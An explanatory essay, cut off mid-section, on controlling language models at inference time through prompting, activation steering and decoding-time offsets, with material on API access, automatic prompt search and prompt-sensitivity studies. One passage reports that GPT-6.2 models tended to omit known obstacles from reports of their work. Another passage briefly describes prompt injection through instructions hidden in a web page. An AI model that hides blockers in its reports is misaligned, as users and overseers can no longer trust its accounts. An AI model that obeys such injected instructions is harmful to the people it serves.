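# Prompting, latent steering and guided decoding: controlling language models without retraining them, and where each fails in new domains

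## Where a language model can be controlled while it runs

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time. Its output depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers often want to change how an existing model behaves, for example to give it a calmer tone, reduce insults, or make it write in a set format. They can train it further, which changes the weights, or they can use inference-time control, which means changing the model's behaviour while it generates text without changing its weights. "Inference" is the field's word for running a trained model.

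Researchers control a running language model in three ways. Prompting changes the model's input. Latent steering, which many papers call activation steering, changes the numbers inside the model as it computes. Decoding-time intervention changes the probabilities of the next piece of text after the model's layers have run. Prompting needs no training and almost no equipment, but a small change of wording can change the answer, and a good prompt for an unfamiliar subject is hard to write. Whether the other two methods do better depends on how they work and what a developer needs to use them.

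### One prediction from start to finish

A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers, including any instructions, examples and system prompt. The system prompt contains standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message. Suppose the prompt is just "The film was".

A program called a tokenizer splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The model converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update them. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation. The largest model tested in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) is Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers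 each.

Every layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the update of token $i$ at layer $\ell$ as

$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big),$$

where MLP is the feed-forward network. Both steps add something to the hidden state and keep what was there. Attention is the only step that moves information from one token to another. Each attention step has several heads working in parallel, and a head multiplies hidden states by learned matrices to get a query $q$ for the current token, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for each token $j$ up to and including it. The head's output is a weighted average of the values:

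$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

with $d_k$ the length of the key vectors. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value goes into the result. Later tokens can draw on earlier ones but not the reverse, which is why an instruction at the top of a prompt can affect everything below it. The feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

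After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the final token ("was") into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. In the notation of Desai and colleagues the logits are $z = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{LN}(h) + b_{\text{out}}$, where LN rescales the hidden state and $W_{\text{out}}$ and $b_{\text{out}}$ are weights. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

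$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2 for "good", 1 for "long" and 0 for "dull", the softmax would give them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The program then samples one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again to get the next token. Before applying the softmax, the program divides every logit by a setting called the temperature. Temperatures below 1 concentrate the probability on the leading tokens, and temperatures above 1 spread it out.

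### Three places to intervene

A control at the input leaves the whole calculation as it was and adds tokens to it. Guardieiro, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, write prompting as

$$x' = p \oplus x = (p_1, \dots, p_K, x_1, \dots, x_T),$$

an instruction $p$ of $K$ tokens joined to the front of an input $x$ of $T$ tokens. The instruction has its effect because attention, at every layer, can draw on the hidden states of its tokens.

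A control on the hidden states changes the vectors themselves, most often by addition:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is a steering vector, a fixed direction that makes some concept or behaviour more or less likely, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Methods add the vector in different places. Guardieiro and colleagues give a general formula that adds it to the output of the feed-forward network in a chosen set of layers, while Desai and colleagues add it to the output of attention. Other methods remove a direction from the hidden state or alter the attention weights $a_j$. All of these methods require software that can change values inside the layers while the model runs.

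A control on the token probabilities waits for the logits and adds an offset $b_t$ to each:

$$P'(t) = \frac{P(t)\,e^{b_t}}{\sum_u P(u)\,e^{b_u}}.$$

In the three-token example, an offset of 2 on "dull" raises its probability from 9% to 42%, the same as that of "good". A very large negative offset bans a token. The offsets can stay fixed, or a program can recompute them at every step, as GeDi does using a smaller language model. The main model's layers never change, but each token it generates becomes part of its input and so influences what follows.

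Prompting adds hidden states for attention to draw on and steering modifies those already there, but the two can have the same effect. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under a mild condition on the weight matrices, there is a vector $r$ such that adding $r$ to the hidden state of the last input token gives exactly the same attention output as appending one more prompt token. This is possible because $r$ shifts both the key and the value of the existing token, so its contribution can match that of the two tokens combined. The theorem covers only one attention head in one layer, with all other hidden states unchanged. Zhu and Zhu construct $r$ for one particular querying token. It also works for a family of others, but the possible error grows with distance from that family. They leave open whether a set of such vectors could reproduce a prompt across a whole model.

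### Domains and domain shift

A domain is a kind of input together with the standard by which people judge outputs on it. Suppose a developer finds that a negative offset on "dull" and a few similar words makes a model's film reviews kinder, and readers like the result. A hospital then uses the same model, with the same offsets, to answer questions about medicines. In this new domain, "dull" mostly describes pain, and pharmacists judge an answer by whether it is correct. The offset still suppresses "dull", even though a good answer may need the word.

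Domain shift is a difference between the data a control was built on and the data it is used on. In the hospital, both the inputs and the standard changed, and either change alone can make a control fail. The data a control was built on is easy to identify for a steering vector (the sample texts used to compute it) or a second model (its training texts). A handwritten prompt is not computed from data, but it still depends on the cases its author had in mind and on where its examples came from.

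### Frozen weights, no training, no labelled data

Descriptions of these methods often conflate three properties that do not always occur together. A method may leave the main model's weights frozen. It may be training-free, meaning it needs no gradient training of any model (gradient training repeatedly makes small adjustments to weights to reduce error on examples). And it may need no labelled data, meaning examples that a person has marked with a category or a right answer.

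Every inference-time control leaves the main model frozen by definition. A plain instruction also needs no training and no labelled data. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt still requires no training, but somebody has to supply the right answers. GeDi requires training a separate, smaller model on labelled text.

Some forms of latent steering require training and others don't, depending on how the steering vector is obtained. Guardieiro and colleagues compared six variants. One takes the average difference between a model's hidden states on positive and negative samples, which requires sorted samples but no training. Another uses the weights of a linear probe, a small classifier that must first be trained to tell the two sets apart. A third finds the main direction in which the hidden states of positive samples vary. It needs no negative samples, but someone still has to know which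 samples are positive. A random vector needs no data and serves only as a baseline.

Even the training-free variants needed data for tuning. Guardieiro and colleagues searched layers 13 to 18 of Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the best place to extract the vector, and tried strengths from 0.1 to 1. They kept the settings that scored highest on held-out examples, as long as an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's outputs) rated the text fluent. A developer who moves to a new domain may have no such examples.

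### What each method requires, and what companies offer

Most developers use the strongest models through an application programming interface (API), which takes in text and returns text while the provider keeps the weights. How much control developers have depends on what else the API exposes.

| Method | Access it needs | Offered for GPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Text in, text out | Yes |
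| Decoding-time intervention | Next-token probabilities at every step, and a way to change them | Mostly withdrawn; companies enforce output formats themselves |
| Latent steering | Hidden states, to read and to overwrite | No |

Developers with text access to a model used to shape its answer by writing the first few words themselves and letting the model continue, a technique called prefilling. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if the answer is prefilled, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* directs developers to the system prompt instead. Google Cloud also tells developers moving to Gemini 4 to remove prefilled turns.

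Access to token probabilities has become scarce. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of the company's interfaces, still describes two relevant settings. One returns log probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The other, "logit_bias", is the offset $b_t$. The developer lists tokens with values from −100 to 100, and the interface adds these to the logits before sampling. Values between −1 and 1 slightly raise or lower a token's probability, while the extremes should ban or force the token. OpenAI warns that support for such settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models, which generate working text before they answer.

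OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, for example, on 3 September 2026 without log probabilities or custom temperature values, according to its *Changelog*. For the other models in the family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both settings unless they switch reasoning off. Developers cannot switch reasoning off on GPT-6.1 Sol or Astra. Among the GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, they can therefore get log probabilities only from GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and only with reasoning off.

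Anthropic and Google offer less. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude. The layer ignores requests for log probabilities and for "logit_bias", and on Claude 4.7 and later models it rejects any temperature below 1. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* introduced log probabilities for Gemini on the Vertex AI platform in July 2025. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a later thread on Google's forum, the developer J_Kvt asked why they had disappeared and was told that they "are no longer returned for 3.X models", by design. Google deprecated temperature and the related sampling settings on 21 July 2026. Google Cloud now recommends that developers who want more predictable output write explicit rules in a system instruction rather than adjusting these settings.

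Even where an API still returns log probabilities, they are not enough for a method like GeDi. GeDi reweights the vocabulary at every step, but the API returns only twenty values from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, and the developer can't change them. A developer could try to work around this by requesting one token at a time, adjusting the choice, and sending the growing answer back for the next token. That amounts to prefilling, which Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 do not accept.

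Structured outputs are one decoding-time control that remains widely available, because the companies run it themselves. A developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the fields an answer must contain, and OpenAI promises that the answer will match it. The usual way to enforce a schema is to give zero probability to every token that would break it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the feature as supported. Structured outputs guarantee the form of an answer but do not affect whether its content is true, polite or safe.

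None of the three companies offers developers a setting for reading or changing hidden states. The "mid-turn steering" that OpenAI advertises for GPT-6 is a form of prompting, since it means sending the model further instructions while it is working.

If a model's weights are not public, an outside developer can control it through the prompt, the schema and little else. The company that owns the model can use any method. Anyone else who wants to steer hidden states or change probabilities needs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and the hardware to run it. That hardware is within reach of a university group. Desai and colleagues steered public Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models, with between 4 and 70 billion weights, on one machine with four 48-gigabyte graphics cards. The need for access also affects which models researchers study. Guardieiro and colleagues chose an 8-billion-weight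 Llama model partly because steering requires access to hidden states, and a result on a model of that size and age may not hold for GPT-6 or Claude.

### How fine-tuning differs

Fine-tuning is the main alternative. A developer collects examples of the desired behaviour and continues gradient training on them, which changes the weights. The new behaviour then applies to every input without an instruction or steering vector, and switching it off for a single request requires going back to the old weights. The developer needs either access to the weights or a company willing to run the training, and OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-6 Astra.

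Tuning also ties the work to one version of a model. A developer who has tuned an older Gemini model cannot transfer the result to a new one. Google Cloud requires a new tuning job and advises against reusing the old training settings. A prompt is text, so it can be used with the new model unchanged, though Google Cloud recommends testing it thoroughly before relying on it.

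## How a prompt controls a model without training

A prompt acts through attention, which lets every later token draw on the tokens of an instruction such as "Reply in French". Heyman and Vandeputte point out in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) that the tokens of an answer can access an added instruction only through attention. The instruction is still available five hundred words into the answer, though attention is by then averaging over many more tokens. Once the developer deletes the instruction, it has no effect on the next request.

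A prompt's influence also varies from token to token. In Llama-3.2-3B, Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt for sycophancy (flattery and easy agreement) strongly changed the hidden states of some tokens but hardly affected others.

Attention explains how an instruction can affect an answer, but not why the model follows it. After its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a model continues whatever text it receives. Given "What is the capital of Peru?", it may produce more quiz questions, because questions often appear in lists.

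Instruction tuning, a second stage of training, changes this. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, sets out the usual recipe. A template turns a raw input and its label into an instruction $x$ and an expected response $y$. A film review with the label "positive" might become the question "Is this review positive or negative?" followed by the review, with "positive" as the response. Gradient training then adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy, which for one such pair is

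$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each token of the expected response, given the instruction and the tokens before it. A model that ignored the instruction could not reduce the loss very far, since the same review needs different responses for classification and translation. With enough different tasks in the training data, the model also learns to follow instructions that were not in that data.

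Prompting requires no training by the developer because the model's maker has already trained the model to follow instructions. The model's tendency to follow them is strong, but no step in its calculation checks whether an answer complies. Compliance also depends on how the prompt is worded. Sadrieh, reviewing earlier work, concludes that standard instruction tuning raises average scores but leaves most of the sensitivity to wording.

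### What instructions, examples and system prompts supply

An instruction selects among things the model can already do. "Write this as a sonnet" works because the training data contained sonnets and text that called them sonnets. If the developer's requirement has no common name, the instruction has to describe it. An instruction can also supply facts the model lacks, such as a shop's returns policy.

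A prompt can show the task through worked examples instead of describing it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann, Ryder et al., 2020) made this technique well known with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights and no instruction tuning. Each prompt contained a handful of solved cases followed by an unsolved one, and GPT-3 continued the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning, although the weights do not change and the model retains nothing after the request.

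Examples in a prompt can help a model even when their labels are wrong. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) replaced the correct labels in example sets with random ones and tested 12 models, including GPT-3. Accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks fell only slightly. Most of the benefit came from showing which labels were possible, what the inputs looked like and how to lay out an answer. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei, Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2023) found that the effect of labels depends on model size. When positive reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa, small models mostly kept to the ordinary meanings, while the largest ones could follow the flipped labels. A developer whose categories differ from everyday usage therefore needs a capable model as well as good examples.

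Examples can also mislead a model, which tends to repeat the label that appears most often among them or the one nearest the end. Sadrieh describes a correction called contextual calibration. The developer submits an empty input such as "N/A", measures which answer the model favours, and adjusts the output probabilities to cancel that bias. This requires access to the probabilities, which few companies still provide.

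The developer writes a system prompt once, and the software sends it with every request, so a rule such as "never quote a price" applies to every conversation. The system prompt can also take priority over the user's message. Special marker tokens separate the two, but these tokens affect the model only because it was trained to respond to them. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao, Leike and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on conflicting instructions so that it would favour the developer's instructions over the user's, and both over any in text from web pages or other tools.

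This ranking is also a trained tendency, and it can fail. The same attention heads process all the text, so an instruction hidden in a web page can compete with the system prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte list these attacks, called prompt injection, among the main drawbacks of controlling a model by prompt.

### Drafting, reading failures, revising

People usually write prompts by trial and error. For example, a developer who wants to sort a shop's customer messages into "refund", "delivery" and "other" might write one sentence naming the three categories, run it on fifty real messages and read the results. The model might sometimes add an explanation after the label, which breaks the program that reads it. It might also label "My parcel never came and I want my money back" as "delivery" when the shop wants "refund".

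The developer adds the instruction "Answer with one word", a rule that any demand for money counts as a refund, and the parcel message as a worked example. The developer then reruns all fifty messages, because a fix can break cases that used to work. For example, the new rule might cause the model to classify a request for compensation for a late delivery as a refund, when the shop would rather send that customer to the delivery team. After a few rounds, the remaining errors are rare or debatable, and the developer stops.

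Manual prompt engineering requires very little equipment, but it is slow and needs someone who can recognise a wrong answer. Sadrieh calls it labour-intensive and notes that developers must repeat it for every task. Heyman and Vandeputte add that for some behaviours, it may not be feasible to find a prompt that works consistently.

Developers can use the same loop on faults in a finished model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which look for behaviour its developers did not intend. But they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays from the company's safety documentation. For example, a model might hand over a finished-looking result without mentioning that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI's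 *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

A developer who uses either model through the API could add an instruction to list every missing file and failed step, then plant an obstacle in some test tasks to check whether the model's reports mention it. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights or the tendency in them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models are also available in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An instruction in one developer's product has no effect in those products.

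### Automatic prompt search

A program can run the same loop. Given test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with reference answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$, a model $M$, and a scoring function $s$, the aim is to find the prompt

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(M(p \oplus x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $p \oplus x_i$ is the prompt joined to the input. Nobody can try every possible text, so most methods improve a pool of candidates step by step:

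1. Propose some candidate prompts, usually by having a language model write them.
2. Run each candidate on the test examples and score the outputs.
3. Keep the best candidates and discard the others.
4. Have a language model write variations on the survivors, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu, Han and colleagues (2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer, an early method for finding prompts automatically. They showed a model several input–output pairs and had it guess the instruction that could have produced them. They then scored the guesses on further examples and kept the best ones. With InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of that period, the top-scoring prompts equalled or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks in one test set and on 17 of 21 in another. Rewriting the prompts they had kept added little,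 because it improved the pool as a whole but often left the top prompt unchanged.

Unlike blind rewording, *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) uses the reasons a prompt failed to improve it. The program runs a prompt on a few examples and records each attempt in full, including the model's reasoning and any comments from the scorer. A language model reads the record, diagnoses the errors and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on those examples, the program scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool of candidate prompts.

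GEPA also finds the best candidate prompts for each validation example separately and picks its next starting point from among them, favouring those that lead on many examples. A prompt that is mediocre overall but solves a few hard cases stays in the pool, so later prompts can build on it. A search that always builds on the prompt with the highest average score can instead get stuck refining one idea.

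The gains varied a great deal between tasks. These are the test scores that Agrawal and colleagues reported for two models, in percent:

| Task | Qwen3 8B, starting prompt | Qwen3 8B, GEPA | GPT-4.1 mini, starting prompt | GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need facts from two articles | 42.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 69.0 |
| HoVer: checking claims against several articles | 35.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 51.7 |
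| PUPA: answering without leaking private details | 80.8 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| IFBench: obeying exact constraints on an answer | 36.9 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 52.7 |

The HotpotQA gains are large, but the starting point was low. The program for that task answers in several steps, each with its own prompt, and the original prompt for one step was a single line naming its inputs and output. GEPA expanded it into detailed rules for identifying which fact was still missing and searching for it. A skilled person would also have improved on the single line, but the table does not show by how much. The comparison with training is more informative. Agrawal and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on HotpotQA by reinforcement learning, using 24,000 runs of the program, and the model scored only 43.3%.

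Other methods generate the candidate prompts differently. Among those Sadrieh reviews, COPLE replaces individual words based on their measured influence on a set of practice tasks. BATPrompt, from 2025, disturbs the inputs and has the model revise the prompt until it works despite the disturbance.

### What "training-free" leaves out

Most automatic prompt search is training-free in the strict sense because it adjusts no weights. But it still needs much of what training needs, including examples. For HotpotQA, Agrawal and colleagues used 150 questions to generate new prompts, 300 to choose between them and another 300 for the final test. A developer in a new field may have no such examples and would have to pay experts to write them.

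The final test must use fresh questions because a search favors lucky prompts as well as good ones. If a developer scores twenty prompts on 50 questions each, and every prompt would be right 70% of the time in the long run, the highest score will average a little over 80%, assuming independent errors. The winning score from the search therefore overstates the prompt's accuracy. The gap is smaller in practice because real prompts tend to fail on the same questions.

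The search also needs a way to score outputs. A program can check labels or sums against the right answer, but scoring tone, helpfulness or safety usually takes an LLM judge, and sometimes more than one. Heyman and Vandeputte filtered answers that a model had produced under steering prompts, using one judge to check for the desired trait and another to check for coherence, since an answer can show a trait such as sycophancy and still be meaningless. Flaws in the scoring function bias the search. For example, if a judge gives longer answers higher scores, the search will favour prompts that produce them.

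Searching for a good prompt also takes many model calls. Scoring 50 candidates on 100 examples takes 5,000 calls per round, and an LLM judge doubles that. Even GEPA, which uses few calls by these standards, needed 6,438 runs to reach its best HotpotQA result with Qwen3 8B. Only 737 of those were used to generate prompts, and the rest were used to score candidates on the validation set.

Prompt search requires most of its computation at the start. Sadrieh contrasts it with aggregation, in which the developer asks the model the same question in several phrasings and combines the answers. With five phrasings, every request takes five calls. A prompt found by search needs one call per request, although a long prompt adds computation because the model has to process all of it each time.

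### Moving a prompt to another model or task

The evidence on whether a prompt optimised for one model works on another is mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that scores dropped considerably when they gave GPT-3 the instructions their search had selected for InstructGPT, and when they did the reverse. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts GEPA had optimised on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by about nine points. The models may account for much of the difference, since InstructGPT was instruction-tuned and GPT-3 was not, whereas Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 mini both were. GEPA's prompts also consist largely of advice about the task, which any model that follows instructions could use.

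There is less reason to expect an optimised prompt to work on a new task, because the search fitted it to particular examples and a particular scorer. Sadrieh notes that developers have to run the search again whenever the task changes. For IFBench, Agrawal and colleagues searched on one set of constraints and tested on constraints not used in the search. On Qwen3 8B, the gain was only 1.7 points, and two competing methods, reinforcement learning and an older prompt optimiser, scored slightly below the starting prompt. Such a small gain is what one would expect if part of the improvement on the other tasks came from fitting the prompt to their kind of question, though harder constraints could also explain it.

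A prompt can also go out of date when a company replaces the model. GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely than its predecessor by default, and OpenAI now suggests that developers reconsider prompts containing "be concise", as Southern reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). An instruction that shortened a wordy model's answers could make the new model's answers too brief. A developer needs the original test examples and scoring method to check for this, so both are worth keeping.

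## Why small changes in a prompt change the answer

Replacing the colons in a working prompt with dashes can change some of the model's answers. Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's output or score when someone alters a prompt without altering its meaning. It matters to anyone who controls a model by prompt, because developers test a few wordings and users then write many others. Researchers agree that outputs change but disagree about how often a right answer becomes a wrong one, partly because they score answers differently.

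### Layout and punctuation

In the best-known early experiment, Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, 2023). A prompt might present each case as "Passage: … || Answer: …", and their program, FormatSpread, could replace the colon, change the capitals in "Passage", alter the spacing, or label the options with Roman numerals instead of letters. The task, the worked examples and their order stayed the same.

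For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten formats $p_1, \dots, p_{10}$ at random and computed the spread,

$$\text{spread} = \max_i \, m(p_i, D) - \min_i \, m(p_i, D),$$

where $m(p_i, D)$ is the model's accuracy on dataset $D$ with format $p_i$. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model from 2023. Ten formats is a small sample, so the true spreads are probably wider.

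To avoid running every format on every question, FormatSpread uses most of its model calls on the formats that look most likely to be the best, and then on those that look most likely to be the worst. This made it practical to try 320 formats on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the median spread was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

No format worked well for every model. Sclar and colleagues compared the 13-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of LLaMA-2 on the same tasks. When one version led by at least two points under one format, switching to another format put the other version ahead by at least two points about 14% of the time. A published comparison that uses a single format can therefore be wrong about which model is better.

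An even smaller change can have a large effect. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character between worked examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. They tested models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The gap between the best and worst separator was 29.4 points for Gemma-2-9B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 18.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, all instruction-tuned. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?".

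Spreads of this kind depend only on the highest and lowest scores. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% across the separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance, and without it the standard deviation would be about 6 points. That is still a lot for a change of punctuation, but a developer who picked a separator at random would usually have lost far less than 45 points.

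### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested a wider range of changes on newer models. They took six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, and altered the questions in four ways:

- Word-level changes add typos or extra spaces, drop small words such as "the", and split or merge words.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
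- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o rewrite the question with different words, with different syntax, or freely.

Some of these changes are severe. The default typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of being selected for errors. An LLM judge checked whether 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level changes were still answerable, and found only five that had lost information needed for the answer.

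For each of the four groups, Romanou and colleagues recorded how far accuracy fell under the most damaging change. These are the drops in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
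| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 | 5.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

The last column averages four worst cases, so it overstates the drop a typical user would see. Typos and stray spaces lower every model's score by at least six points, while paraphrases lower most models' scores by less than one.

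Larger models are often less sensitive to small prompt changes, but developers cannot rely on this. Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller ones, but their averages support this only in part. Claude Opus 4.5 lost the least performance of all the models they tested in full, and Llama 3.1 70B lost half as much as Llama 3.1 8B. However, GPT-5 lost more than Qwen3 32B, and Qwen3 8B lost more than Qwen3 4B, whose average loss was 4.60. Su and colleagues found no benefit from size when they compared Llama 3.1 8B with the 70B version.

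Reasoning before answering makes a model slightly less sensitive to prompt changes. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning first, three of the most damaging word-level changes lowered its score by 2.38 points instead of 2.79. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more. Both models are several releases old, so Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may be more or less sensitive than these figures suggest.

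A single perturbation also changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting any swap, even one between neighbours with nearly equal scores. Adding spaces around punctuation left the rank correlation at 0.91, where 1 means identical rankings, but padding with line breaks lowered it to 0.63.

Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model answers a question correctly under a given perturbation and 0 if it does not. The variance of $Y$ over all questions and perturbations splits into two parts:

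$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompt effect}},$$

where $D$ is the question and $P$ the perturbation. The item-difficulty part is large if the model consistently gets some questions right and others wrong. The prompt part is large if the same question goes from right to wrong as its form changes. The prompt part made up roughly half the total for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

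These shares are upper bounds on the effect of wording, because the researchers ran each prompt only once and some answers may have changed through random sampling. The shares also depend on the perturbations used, since heavier typos would raise them.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates that differed in wording and in how they asked for the answer, and scored the results in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method counts the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its choice, regardless of what the model writes. In the other method, an LLM judge reads the full response and decides whether it matches the correct answer.

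On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, depending on the template. Using the LLM judge instead reduced the standard deviation across templates from 0.28 to 0.005. It also made the rankings of the four open-weight models more consistent, raising the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

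Rigid scoring can go wrong when a template changes the form of the answer. If the model was about to write "The correct answer is B", every answer letter may have a tiny probability of being the next token. The order of those probabilities then has little to do with the answer the model would have given. A rule-based scorer can avoid such errors if it recognises equivalent answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used software that treats equivalent expressions as equal, and the resulting rankings were about as stable as the judge's.

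The criticism applies to FormatSpread. Sclar and colleagues based most of their results on option probabilities. They also tried checking whether the output began with the expected answer, which gave even larger spreads. That method would also miss a correct answer in an unexpected form. The 76-point gap may therefore include many answers that a person would have accepted.

The results on paraphrasing largely agree. Hua and colleagues reworded instructions and changed answer formats, but did not test typos or padding. In Brittlebench, paraphrasing was also the mildest change for most models, and none of the six open-weight models lost more than 1.2 points to it. GPT-5 was the exception, with a loss of 5.66 points, but that estimate is imprecise because the loss varied a great deal between benchmarks. Resampling the six benchmarks gave a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

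*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) found a larger effect in a smaller experiment. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each answered about 600 school science questions, both in the original wording and in a paraphrase written by the other model. Accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower on the paraphrases. Most of the changed answers went from right to wrong, but a substantial minority went from wrong to right. The quality of the paraphrases may explain much of the drop, because 7-billion-parameter models wrote them and manual checks found that some added or left out information. Navarro Carranza also notes that the strict output format seems to have caused some of the errors.

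Scoring probably also explains part of the padding results. Romanou and colleagues told the models to put their answer inside a special tag, and scored only the letter inside it. With worked examples in the prompt, padding with quotation marks cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. Most of the questions have four or five options, so random guessing would score 20% or more. A model that scores far below that is probably failing to put a readable answer in the tag, rather than choosing the wrong option.

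Whether a correct label inside a long explanation counts as an error depends on the use. The shop's message sorter needs a bare label, so rigid scoring is appropriate there. A person reading the same answer in a chat window would have no trouble with it.

Other failures would count as failures under any reasonable scoring method. Romanou and colleagues also tested models on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. After word-level changes to the prompts, Qwen3 32B's score fell from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models had copied broken spacing from the prompts into their code, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which cannot run.

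### A stable average can hide changing answers

A stable average does not show that wording leaves individual answers alone. Suppose a model answers ten questions under two phrasings of the same instruction:

| Questions | Phrasing A | Phrasing B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Right | Right |
| 6 and 7 | Right | Wrong |
| 8 and 9 | Wrong | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Score | 7 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |

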